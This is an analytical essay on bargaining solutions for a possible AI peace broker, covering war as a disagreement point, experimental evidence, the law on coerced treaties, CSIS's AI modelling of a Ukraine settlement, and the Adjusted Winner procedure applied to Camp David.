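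The choice of baseline matters especially in an occupation. If A's army took part of the region last year and the broker uses the armed status quo as the disagreement point, A's baseline includes the conquered land, and the broker divides only the further gains from an agreement. A would say this starts from the facts, while B would say it ratifies an invasion.

Existing boundaries can still be a sensible baseline if there is a reason to use them, such as stability. New states in Latin America and Africa largely kept their colonial boundaries under the principle of *uti possidetis*. The boundaries were often arbitrary, but disputing all of them could have caused many wars. That reason for keeping them would apply even if they were unfair.

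Legal entitlement is another candidate. If a treaty clearly gives A 0.4 of the region and B 0.6, the payoffs already add up to 1, so the formula has no surplus to divide and returns the treaty's terms. If the law is unclear, each state's baseline could be what it would expect from a court, minus its legal costs. With an expected judgment of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and costs of 0.05 each, the baseline is (0.35, 0.55) and the award is again 0.4 and 0.6. When legal costs are equal, the formula therefore reproduces the expected judgment, and A would still prefer war to that award.

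A war baseline may also conflict with international law. The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory, and Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Under a war baseline, A's ability to fight affects the terms even if A never mentions its army, so it's unclear whether Article 52 would apply. But B could argue that it does if B later wanted to leave the treaty.

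Some theorists derive the baseline from the set of possible outcomes instead. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen 2007) extends Nash's axioms to problems that have no disagreement point. The rule chooses the deal and the reference point together to maximize the product of the gains. If each state could get anything from nothing to the whole region, the rule sets the reference point at zero for both and splits the region equally. But if the possible outcomes also include a ruinous war with payoffs of −0.2 for A and −1 for B, the rule takes that war as the reference point and gives A a payoff of 0.9. The broker therefore still influences the baseline when it decides which disasters to include.

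József Sákovics and a co-author model bargaining as a series of partial agreements, with a disagreement point that depends on how a conflict over the remaining issues would end. In the war example, the states might first agree on what war would give them, 0.65 and 0.15 of the region. If a fight over the remaining 0.2 would go the same way, they would next take 65 per cent and 15 per cent of that, and so on. A ends up with about 0.81 of the region, more than the 0.75 it gets from an equal split of the surplus. Dividing the surplus equally is therefore a further choice, even after the broker has accepted war as the baseline.

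### War as a limit on the deal

The usual defence of counting threats is that states will ignore a broker that leaves them out. If the broker proposes an equal split, A can refuse and fight, and B then gets 0.15 instead of the 0.25 it would have got from a settlement that used war as the baseline. Refusing to reward A's army could therefore hurt B more than A. Threats also affect the outcome whether or not the broker mentions them, because A's negotiators know what A would get from a war.

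This argument shows that A must get at least 0.65, but not that A should get 0.75. A broker can start from a baseline it considers fair, use the war payoffs only as a limit, and choose the acceptable deal closest to the fair one. Starting from an equal split or the armed status quo, it would propose 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The theory of outside options predicts the same deal when A would have to start the war deliberately, so the proposal isn't unrealistic.

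A would object that it gains nothing from peace under this proposal. It would also be indifferent between signing and fighting, so a small error in the broker's estimate of A's war payoff could lead to war. The broker could offer A a margin, say 0.68, and explain that the extra 0.03 is meant to make the deal safe. This seems better than a war baseline for a broker that wants to be candid, because it separates what A can claim on grounds of fairness from what the broker concedes to A's strength. But the broker would need to defend its fair baseline, and it would still need the war payoffs, which are difficult to estimate.

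### What people do with a better fallback

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people treat outside options as a baseline or as a limit. Suppose two players can divide £10, and one of them can leave the talks and collect £3. If the £3 counts as that player's disagreement payoff, they get £6.50 under the Nash solution. If it is only a limit, the players split the money equally. With an outside option of £6, the same player would get £8 in the first case and £6 in the second.

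*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared treating an outside option as the disagreement point, which had been the convention in economic modelling, with treating it as a limit on the deals a party will accept. Treating it as a limit predicted well in comparison with the convention, which favours that method, at least as a description of how people bargain.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside option, the cost of delay, the chance of termination and who moved first. Players' behaviour largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, although it did differ more where the predictions differed more. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

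In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, 1995), one player claimed a share of a sum. The other could either make a claim too or opt out for a fixed payment, which left the first player with nothing. Players given this choice usually stayed in when the payment was small but often opted out when it was large, even though theories that stress efficiency predicted they would stay. A strong state may likewise reject a broker's proposal that gives it only slightly more than its fallback.

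Disagreement payoffs also matter less in practice than the formulas imply. When payoffs equal shares, the formulas predict that adding 10 percentage points to a player's disagreement payoff will raise that player's share by 5 points, and that adding 10 to the opponent's will lower it by 5. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested this in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, with disagreement payoffs that varied at random between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum at stake. Both players knew all the figures.

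In one version of Anbarci and Feltovich's bargaining experiment, the players each made a single simultaneous demand, and both got their disagreement payoffs if the demands added up to too much. Adding 10 points to a player's own disagreement payoff raised that player's demand by only about 2 points, and the total response to both disagreement payoffs was about 40 per cent of the predicted level. In the other version, players could exchange offers freely until time ran out, and the response was about 60 per cent of the predicted level. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion cannot explain so weak a response but that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

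Unlike A in the war example, no player in that experiment had a fallback worth more than half the sum, so an equal split was always better than disagreement for both players. In a later experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 participants earned their fallbacks by encoding strings of letters at 15p each and then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player earned a fallback of more than £5.

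| | Single simultaneous demand | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits among agreements, no fallback above half | 54% | 42% |
| Equal splits among agreements, one fallback above half | 5% | 8% |
| Response as a share of prediction, no fallback above half | 27% | 67% |
| Response as a share of prediction, one fallback above half | 70% | 82% |

The last two rows count every pair, including those that failed to agree. With free exchange and one dominant fallback, the experiment could not distinguish the response from the full response predicted. Equal splits therefore seem to protect the weaker side mainly when the stronger side would still gain from them.

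An exception is a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, described by Anbarci and Feltovich, in which one player had a fallback of about 80 per cent of the sum and the other had almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, so the stronger players accepted far less than they could have had by refusing. But the players bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, which may have made the stronger ones reluctant to press their advantage.

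The subjects were students bargaining over small sums, so the percentages don't carry over to governments. But the results suggest that when neither state's fallback is overwhelmingly strong, a broker that applied the formula exactly would give more weight to the stronger side's advantage than people tend to when they bargain themselves.

### What the formulas reward

A rule satisfies disagreement-point monotonicity if a party's payoff rises whenever its own disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that, for two parties, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies a strict form of this axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives and some standard requirements.

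Kalai and Smorodinsky's original quadrilateral, with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), shows how the Nash solution can fail the strict form. If party 1's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 0.1, the Nash solution stays at (0.75, 0.75), because moving away from that corner in either direction would reduce one party's gain by a larger proportion than it would raise the other's. The egalitarian solution moves to about (0.78, 0.68). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also moves in party 1's favour, but it violates independence.

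The same paper discusses a related axiom about interim agreements. If both parties' disagreement payoffs move part of the way towards the final deal, the deal should not change. A broker using a solution that satisfies this axiom could arrange a ceasefire or a prisoner exchange as a step towards a treaty without reopening the treaty's terms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can violate the axiom. In the division example, it gives A about 0.62 of the gas field, but if the states first secure half of their agreed payoffs and then apply the solution again, A gets 0.64. The Nash solution gives A two thirds both times.

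Monotonicity, under which a state with a better alternative can expect better terms, seems reasonable but depends on each party's power to block a deal. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, found that expected payoffs rise with a party's disagreement value when everyone must consent but can fall with it under majority rule. One reason is that a member with a high disagreement value demands more in return for its vote, so the others can form a majority without it. A regional bloc that settled disputes by majority vote might therefore give its most self-sufficient member a worse deal than a broker who needed every member's consent.

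Under the axiom, it does not matter how a state improves its fallback. Finding another supplier raises its share as much as buying missiles does, if both improve the fallback by the same amount. Under a war baseline, A's share rises by 0.05 for each 0.1 that it adds to its own war payoff or takes off B's.

Using war only as a limit changes this incentive but does not remove it. As long as A's war payoff is below its fair share, raising that payoff does not change what A gets, so a weak state has no reason to arm for the sake of the talks. Above that level, each extra 0.1 raises A's share by the full 0.1, twice as much as under a war baseline. Using war only as a limit therefore gives B more of the region today, but gives A a stronger reason to arm before the next round of talks.

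A war baseline can also lead both states to waste resources on weapons. Suppose either state can spend 0.04 on weapons that add 0.1 to its own war payoff. If A buys them, its share of the region rises by 0.05, so A gains 0.01 overall and B loses 0.05. If B then does the same, the division returns to what it was and each state is 0.04 poorer.

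## Expected war as the disagreement point

The war payoffs of 0.65 for A and 0.15 for B follow from a standard model of why states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated war as a gamble that both sides pay to enter. State A wins with probability p, and the winner gets its favourite outcome, here the whole region. Whoever wins, A pays a cost cA and B pays a cost cB. If each state's payoff equals its share, war is worth

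- A: p − cA
- B: 1 − p − cB

If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.05 and B 0.15, then A expects 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 and B expects 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15.

A prefers any share above 0.65 to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.15 to fighting, so A's share has to stay below 0.85. Fearon calls the interval between 0.65 and 0.85 the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two states' costs of war, so both states prefer some deal to war whenever war costs them anything. Fearon asked why states fight anyway, and his main answers were that they hide information from each other and cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

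The model assumes that the region is divisible, that there is a true probability of victory, and that neither state enjoys gambling. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. Suppose war cost nothing, but B's payoff were the square root of its share, as in the division example. B would value its 30 per cent chance of winning the whole region the same as a guaranteed 9 per cent of it. Both states would then prefer any settlement giving A between 70 and 91 per cent to war, and the Nash solution would leave B with about 19 per cent. B's dislike of the gamble would therefore reduce its share, much as a cost of war does.

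### What a low cost of war earns

When payoffs equal shares, splitting the surplus over war equally gives

A's share = p + (cB − cA) / 2

If the two states' costs are equal, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. Otherwise the state with the lower costs gets more than its chance of winning, and the other gets less. In the war example, A's costs are 0.10 lower than B's, which raises A's share from 0.70 to 0.75.

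A state's war costs may be low because its army is better equipped and loses fewer soldiers, or because its government minds the losses less. Suppose the war would kill as many of A's soldiers as B's, but A's ministers give each death a third of the weight that B's ministers do. This difference alone could produce costs of 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. A would gain 0.05 of the region because its ministers care less about their soldiers' deaths.

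A state's cost of war can also be low because its government badly wants the region. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning, so if A's ministers came to value the region twice as much, cA would halve. Scale invariance was supposed to keep such intensity from affecting the shares, but with war as the baseline it does affect them, because a state that wants the region more is readier to fight for it. A broker might accept this as a legitimate reason for a larger share and still object to rewarding indifference to casualties, but it cannot tell the two apart from cA alone.

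Leaders may also escape costs that their citizens bear. Fearon thought this important in practice but left it out of his model. A broker could count the citizens' costs instead of the leaders'. If the war would cost A's citizens 0.20, A's award would fall to 0.675, which A's ministers would still prefer to war. If it would cost the citizens more than 0.25, the award would fall below 0.65 and the ministers would rather fight. A broker can therefore only partly avoid rewarding a callous government. Even if the broker uses war only as a limit on the deal, callousness raises the minimum that A will accept. A's ministers would settle for 0.55 instead of 0.65 if they valued their soldiers as B's ministers value theirs.

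### The case for a war baseline

Neither state would fight to overturn a deal that gives A a share between 0.65 and 0.85, at least while the balance of power stays the same. A share of 0.75, the middle of this bargaining range, leaves each state 0.10 better off than fighting, so both would still prefer it to war if the broker's estimate of p were wrong by less than 0.10. A broker that cared only about preventing war could therefore choose 0.75 without claiming that it was fair.

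B might also prefer this broker to no broker. In one of Fearon's models, A unilaterally changes the status quo, and B has to accept the change or fight. If A knows B's payoffs, it takes 0.85 of the region, the most that B will tolerate. The broker's proposal would leave B with 0.10 more.

These arguments assume that war is a real prospect. Suppose A holds 0.70 of the region, B holds the rest, and neither spends anything on defence. Both would lose by fighting, and A expects only 0.65 from war. Yet a broker with a war baseline would move the border to give A 0.75, even though neither state had any reason to start a war. A broker should at least check whether the existing division is in the bargaining range before it lets war payoffs change it.

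The larger objection is that a war baseline turns the odds of conquest into an entitlement. Suppose B has lawfully held the whole region for a century and A has no claim to it. The formula still gives A 0.75, because its only inputs are the odds of winning and the costs of war. The only honest argument a broker could then give B for accepting is that B would lose more by refusing.

### Treaties procured by force

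International law rejects some of the deals that a war baseline would produce, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties procured by unlawful force. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, describes how recent this rule is. Before the First World War, coerced peace treaties were binding. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui defended them with an argument close to the modern case for a war baseline, that without such treaties enemies could hope for peace only by destroying each other.

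States moved away from this view after the Paris Peace Pact of 1928 outlawed war as a way of settling disputes. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and forced China to cede it, the United States refused to recognise the change, and the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty not to recognise such treaties. The Munich Agreement of 1938, under which Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany, made the old view look worse, because the concession did not prevent war.

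Article 52 covers armed force but not economic pressure, and it requires a causal link between the force and the treaty. It does not cover lawful self-defence or force that the Security Council has authorised. A treaty's validity can therefore depend on who attacked whom. If B attacked first and A is winning a lawful defensive war, A can demand reparations or limits on B's army. If A attacked first, a treaty with the same terms is void. The formula does not include who attacked first, so A's war payoff could be 0.65 in both cases.

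The objection is weaker when two armed rivals have not fought. Rasmussen notes that a state can declare itself able and willing to use force without making an unlawful threat. But a broker's records of its calculations would make the causal link easier to prove. B's lawyers could rerun the formula with p at 0.5 instead of 0.7 and show that A's share would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.55.

Rasmussen applies the rule to proposals for ending Russia's war against Ukraine. He argues that a treaty ceding Ukrainian land in exchange for peace would be void, and so would one that returned the land but bound Ukraine to neutrality or demilitarisation. A ceasefire that left both sides' legal claims intact, like the arrangements between India and Pakistan in Kashmir, would probably be lawful, although Russia would still have a duty to withdraw. A broker could use war payoffs to judge whether both armies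 would respect a ceasefire line, without awarding either state the land behind it.

One objection is that the rule prolongs wars by ruling out the terms that would end them. Rasmussen answers that the rule prevents other wars by making conquest less rewarding, and that concessions often fail to satisfy an aggressor. His main example is the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which made concessions to Russia and did not prevent the invasion of 2022. This is one case, and nobody knows what Russia would have done without the agreements.

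The model illustrates the deterrent effect. Suppose other countries would refuse to recognise A's conquest, so that the region would be worth only 0.8 to A if it won the war. A's war payoff would fall to 0.51, and its award under a war baseline would fall from 0.75 to 0.68. Non-recognition would weaken A in the talks even if the broker ignored the law.

It is much less certain how often the rule would undo a treaty. Rasmussen found that peace agreements since 1945 have almost never included formal concessions by a victim to an aggressor, which fits his view that states take the prohibition seriously. But no international body has yet voided a peace agreement under Article 52, and no party to an agreement in his dataset has formally sought such a ruling. A state that wanted to leave a coerced treaty would therefore have few precedents to rely on.

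### Estimating the odds

A broker that uses expected war as the disagreement point needs an estimate of p, and the two governments may disagree about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 per cent. Fearon notes that the two estimates added up to more than 1. This was partly because Japan knew much more about Russian forces than Russia knew about the Japanese army.

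Suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and B thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. With the same costs as before, A expects 0.75 from war and B expects 0.35. These add up to 1.10, but the region is worth only 1, so no division satisfies both and the formula has no surplus to divide. If the broker uses its own estimate of 0.7, it proposes 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A expects to do just as well by fighting, and B expects to do better. The broker's estimate helps only if it leads the governments to revise their own.

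An AI broker might be able to estimate each side's odds in a war if both gave it military secrets in confidence. If Fearon is right, rational governments with the same information would agree about those odds. But each government also has reasons to exaggerate or hide its strength, and the broker would have to explain its estimate without revealing the secrets behind it. It may also be hard to inspect the broker's reasoning. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Michigan Public in *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) that it is "really difficult to know why" a model calculates as it does.

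A good record at forecasting conflict would not fully solve this problem. Researchers can check a system's predictions about whether fighting will break out against what happens. But the broker needs to know who would win a war that it is trying to prevent, and if it succeeds, nobody can check the answer. Even predictions of whether war will break out may have limited accuracy. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

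Comparing the two armies is also a poor way to estimate war payoffs. Brewer (2026), in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, describes how the United States struggled to use its military superiority to get the terms it wanted from Iran after it began a campaign there in February 2026. In her view, the ability to hold out for better terms often matters more than material power. In the model, a state with this ability loses little by fighting. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning but would lose 0.40 in a long war, and B would lose only 0.05, A's award would be 0.625. A broker that looked only at the odds would overstate A's position.

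The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, although many wars are fought over much less. Suppose A and B each hold half of the region, and A could fight for one district worth 0.2 on B's side. A would have the same 70 per cent chance of winning, and each state would lose 0.02 from the fighting. The war payoffs would be 0.62 for A and 0.34 for B, and A's award would be 0.64 instead of 0.75. A would therefore want the broker to believe that any war would be over the whole region.

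Whether a war would stay limited depends partly on whether both sides recognise the same limits. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that enemies need focal points, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, that each expects the other to respect. He is writing about a possible war between AI systems and people, who may not share such limits, but rival states can also disagree about them. The broker would have to guess which limits would still hold after the first weeks of fighting.

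### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons can make the harm from war far greater than the value of the prize. Suppose the region is worth 1 to each state and A's payoff from nuclear war is −10. Either state would accept any division of the region to avoid such a war, even one that gave it nothing. The bargaining range then includes every possible division, and the formulas give very different results.

| B's payoff from nuclear war | A's share under the Nash and egalitarian solutions | A's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
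|---|---|---|
| −10.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −11 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| −20 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The Nash and egalitarian solutions depend on the difference between the two catastrophes. If B's catastrophe is 10 per cent worse than A's, A gets the entire region. It might be worse because B has more cities to lose or because B's government cares more about the people in them, and neither seems a good reason to give B nothing. No broker could measure these payoffs to within 10 per cent.

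The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is much less sensitive. Nearly all of each state's largest possible gain comes from avoiding the war, so any division gives both states nearly all of that gain. The rule gives each state the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which leads to a nearly equal split unless one catastrophe is far worse than the other. This makes it more attractive for nuclear rivals, but the result assumes that the states can exchange only the region. If they could also make large payments to each other, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would match the Nash solution.

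A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over one region. The more realistic danger is that a conventional war would escalate into one. Suppose the chance of this is 1 per cent and the payoffs from nuclear war are −10 for A and −11 for B. The expected payoffs from war fall to about 0.54 for A and 0.04 for B. A's award is still about 0.75, but the bargaining range now runs from 0.54 to 0.96. If the chance is 5 per cent, A would accept any share above 0.12 and B would accept any division.

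A small risk of escalation therefore barely changes the award in this example, but it gives a broker that uses war only as a limit far more room to choose a deal on other grounds. It also weakens the main argument for a war baseline, because both nuclear states would prefer a wide range of deals to war. The broker would still need to know whether the governments believed the risk was real. If A thought that B would never use its weapons, A might hold out for 0.65.

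### CSIS's modelling of Ukraine

CSIS has used AI to explore settlements of the war in Ukraine, mostly from texts and expert opinion. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025), researchers gave a language model the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked it to identify what peace agreements have in common and what might obstruct a deal, then to draft three settlements. The inputs included no estimate of either side's chance of winning or of the cost of fighting on.

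All three drafts had Russian forces withdrawing to varying extents. The most ambitious proposed a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine, which the researchers considered contrary to Ukrainian and Western interests. They had to prompt the model again to get a version closer to what Ukraine wanted, and that version contradicted itself by keeping Ukraine non-aligned while allowing it to join NATO later. This prompting was reasonable for CSIS, which wanted to help Western policymakers. A broker could not work this way, because Russia could ask for another round of prompting on its own behalf.

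CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* project comes closer to a bargaining problem. Users of its simulator assemble a treaty from 20 possible terms covering territory, security, the economy and justice. Experts scored each term from 0 to 10 for how well it would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and for how willing each party would be to compromise on it. Each party also has a minimum satisfaction level, which CSIS based on the party's best alternative to an agreement. Below that level, the party would probably leave the talks.

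The threshold serves as a disagreement payoff, but only as a minimum. The simulator does not measure gains above it and divide them by a formula. When a draft leaves a party below its threshold or badly dissatisfied, the optimisation feature suggests terms to reconsider. This partly resembles the egalitarian rule, which raises the smaller gain, and like that rule it depends on whether a 6 for Ukraine means the same as a 6 for Russia. The scores are experts' judgements about the parties, not reports from them, and the description of the method does not explain how CSIS turned each side's alternatives into a number.

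In November 2025, CSIS applied its survey to President Trump's peace plan. *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* reports that experts saw the most promise in reconstruction, Western investment and the use of Ukraine's gas pipelines. They considered a cap on Ukraine's armed forces a nonstarter and put Ukrainian satisfaction with it close to zero. CSIS then reran the survey with a language model in place of the experts. The model's answers largely matched the experts' on which terms would break a deal, but they were more negative about sanctions relief and indicated more room for bargaining over NATO membership.

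This agreement is weak evidence that the model can forecast what governments will accept. Both sets of scores could share errors, since language models learn from the kind of analysis that experts publish, and there was no actual treaty to test either set against. CSIS itself warned that models have difficulty keeping up with rapid political change and need experts to check them.

CSIS's researchers accounted for the military situation mainly through their own judgement. They thought the plan's terms on territory and Ukraine's army were the ones Ukraine was least likely to accept, unless its military collapsed or the Western coalition split. They also expected Ukraine to lose territory unless the battlefield situation changed fundamentally. They thought the plan was most likely to fail over formal recognition of Russian control and limits on Ukraine's army, which are also among the terms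 that Rasmussen argues would make a treaty void. A model that scored terms only on acceptability would begin to recommend these two if Ukraine's army were close enough to defeat.

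## Which issues and agreements are on the table

Users of the CSIS simulator can draft treaties only from a list of 20 possible terms. Any broker that applies a bargaining formula needs a similar list, because the formula can only choose from a feasible set that someone has already built. Kıbrıs says this set should include every agreement physically open to the parties, even those that one of them would find unreasonable. But two states could sign so many different treaties that a broker has to leave most of them out, and its omissions can change the deal it proposes.

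### Deals that look unrealistic

Suppose A and B divide one unit of a good, each state's payoff equals its share, and both get 0 without a deal. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each state half. Now suppose the broker's staff first remove every deal that gives B more than half, because they think A would never sign one. None of the three solutions had selected any of the removed deals.

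The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2), as the independence axiom requires, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (2/3, 1/3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state the same fraction of its ideal payoff. B's ideal payoff has fallen from 1 to 1/2 while A's is still 1, so A now gets twice as much as B. B loses a third of its share because the staff removed deals that B had little hope of getting.

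Under the Nash solution, removing deals that favor B does not hurt B until the removals include the deal the solution would have chosen. If the staff remove every deal that gives B more than a quarter, B gets a quarter under the Nash solution and a fifth under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A's diplomats would therefore have a reason to call generous offers to B unthinkable. A broker could at least run the formula with and without the disputed deals and show both governments the difference.

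Including deals that one side would reject can also change the solution. The standard Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves these deals out when calculating ideal payoffs, but Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that includes them. In the war example, the standard version gives A 0.75 of the region and the variant gives it about 0.71. A gets less under the variant because each state's ideal payoff becomes the whole region, which is much further above B's war payoff than above A's.

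### Bundling issues

Suppose A and B dispute fishing grounds, worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and pasture, worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they settle the issues separately and split each one equally, each state gets 2 in total. If they settle both together, A can take the fishing grounds and B the pasture, and each gets 3. All four main solutions choose this deal when both issues are negotiated together.

James Sebenius's *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) analyses how negotiators add and remove issues and parties to change what they can agree on. Linking issues can make a deal possible where none was before, but it can also leave one side worse off than under a narrower deal.

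Suppose the broker adds a transit route across B's land to the agenda, and B can grant it in full or in part. The full route would raise A's payoff by 2 and lower B's by 1. Under the Nash solution, B grants three quarters of the route, so A's payoff rises from 3 to 4.5 and B's falls from 3 to 2.25. Under the utilitarian solution, B grants the whole route and its payoff falls to 2. In both cases B gets nothing in return, because it already has all the pasture and A could compensate it only with fishing rights, which are worth three times as much to A as to B. If the states could instead make payments that both valued equally, A would pay B 1.5 for the whole route and each would get 3.5. B therefore has a good reason to oppose adding the route unless the agenda also includes payments.

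The order of the talks also matters. The broker could get a provisional agreement on one issue, treat it as the new disagreement point, and then open talks on the whole package, including the first issue. The table shows the payoffs for A and B.

| Order of talks | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 4.50, 2.25 | 3.73, 2.63 | 3, 3 |
| Fishing grounds first | 4.75, 2.13 | 4.10, 2.45 | 3, 3 |
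| Pasture first | 3.25, 2.88 | 3.25, 2.88 | 3, 3 |

Under the Nash solution, A gains 1.5 if the talks begin with the fishing grounds instead of the pasture. A broker that announced its formula but chose the agenda itself could still favour either side.

Kalai's step-by-step condition rules this out. If one feasible set contains another, solving the smaller problem first and using the result as the disagreement point for the larger one must lead to the same deal as solving the larger one directly. The egalitarian solution meets this condition because every step gives the parties equal gains and so keeps them on the same line from the original disagreement point to the edge of the feasible set. Under the Nash solution, a provisional deal that gives the parties unequal gains can change the direction of the next step.

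Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, studied a related problem, in which the parties know that some agreements are possible but are unsure about others, perhaps because a parliament has yet to vote. He asked when they could sign an interim deal that protects both if talks collapse, without affecting the final terms. Requiring that such a deal be possible, along with some mild conditions, leaves only the proportional solutions, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio (1 to 1 for the egalitarian solution). *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker form of Kalai's condition can also support the utilitarian solution, restricted to deals that leave neither party worse off than disagreement.

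A broker could also have the parties reach agreement in very small steps. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, found that as the steps shrink, the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and many others lead to the same sequence of agreements, which depends only on how each party ranks the outcomes. In the division example, B gets a third of the gas field under the ordinary Nash solution. B would get about half if the broker opened the field for division in very small portions, because B's payoff function is almost straight over each portion. But the result still depends on the order in which issues arise, so the two governments would argue about the agenda instead of which solution to use.

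### Adjusted Winner and the Camp David issues

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed a procedure called Adjusted Winner for disputes over several issues. It works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a list of issues and on what winning each one would mean.
2. Each party privately distributes 100 points among the issues.
3. Each issue goes to the party that put more points on it.
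4. The party with the higher total hands back issues, or parts of them, until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue on which the ratio of its points to the other party's is smallest.

Adjusted Winner divides at most one issue. It gives both parties equal point totals, and because each party's ideal payoff is 100 points, these are also equal fractions of their ideal payoffs. The result is therefore the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when both parties' disagreement payoff is 0.

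Brams and Taylor applied their adjusted winner procedure to the September 1978 Camp David talks, which President Jimmy Carter hosted between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. FIU's *MGF 1107/ Classroom examples/ Chapter 13*, a page from a mathematics course, lists the hypothetical points that Brams and Taylor assigned.

| Issue | Israel | Egypt | Initial winner |
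|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai Peninsula | 35 | 55 | Egypt |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| West Bank and Gaza Strip | 20 | 10 | Israel |
| Formal link between the accords and Palestinian autonomy | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| Israeli recognition of Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 | Egypt |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 | Israel |

Egypt starts with 75 points and Israel with 60. Egypt then concedes a sixth of its position on Sinai, which leaves each side with about 65.8 points.

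Brams and Togman (1996) concluded in *Camp David* that the actual agreement reflected this result quite well, and that the procedure would probably have produced it faster and with less sense of crisis. Israel returned all of Sinai, but the 1979 peace treaty limited the forces Egypt could keep there, and those limits could count as the sixth of Sinai that the procedure gave Israel. This match is weak evidence for the procedure, because scholars chose the points years later, when they knew what each side had accepted.

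The result also depends heavily on the list of issues. If the broker had treated the link to Palestinian autonomy and the recognition of Palestinian rights as one issue, worth 15 points to Israel and 25 to Egypt, Egypt would have won it and would have had to give Israel a third of Sinai instead of a sixth. Each side would have got only 61.7 points, because the link could no longer go to Israel and the recognition of rights to Egypt.

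Leaving an issue out can matter even more. According to Masaryk University course slides that draw on Lawrence Wright's book about the summit, Begin was ready to return Sinai in exchange for peace but insisted that the other territories captured in 1967 stay out of the talks. If the broker had accepted this, removed the West Bank and Gaza, and scaled the remaining points back up to 100, Israel's share of Sinai would have risen to about 32 per cent. Israel would also have kept the West Bank and Gaza, which it already held, without their counting toward its share of the points, as they do when they are on the list.

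NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a site that draws on Brams and Taylor's books, says the parties need to bargain hard over the list of issues before they can use the procedure. It also says the issues must be separable, so that winning one does not change the value of another. Otherwise, the points cannot meaningfully be added. The Camp David issues hardly meet this condition, because a formal link to Palestinian autonomy would have affected the value of controlling the West Bank. The FIU page also describes Egyptian control of Sinai as a condition of any agreement, which a score of 55 out of 100 cannot express.

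For the one issue that the parties have to divide, the site suggests that a mediator could announce the percentages without saying which side gets the larger one. The parties would then work out what the split means in practice before either knew which part it would receive. An AI broker could do this easily, and the procedure would make the definition of a partial win harder to slant toward one side.

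### Writing the draft

At Camp David, the American team wrote a single text instead of using points. It listened to each side's objections, revised the text, and asked for a yes or no only at the end. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who made the method famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981), counted some 23 drafts in 13 days. Neither leader had to make a concession until he could see the whole deal, which helps when each fears that the other will take any concession and give nothing in return.

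The method gives the drafter a great deal of influence, because the drafter decides which improvements to look for first. Suppose the opening draft splits the fishing grounds and the pasture equally, so that each state gets 2, and the drafter then makes only revisions that harm neither side. One series of revisions leaves A at 2 and raises B to 3.33, while another does the reverse. Both final drafts are efficient, and neither government would have had grounds to object to any single revision.

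Pressure from the parties can also influence the drafter. Commentary's *Who Won at Camp David?* reports that William Quandt, who worked on the talks for Carter, believed Carter had to extract concessions from Sadat because Begin would not move. A broker that revised its text wherever it met the least resistance would also reward stubbornness, even if it favored neither state.

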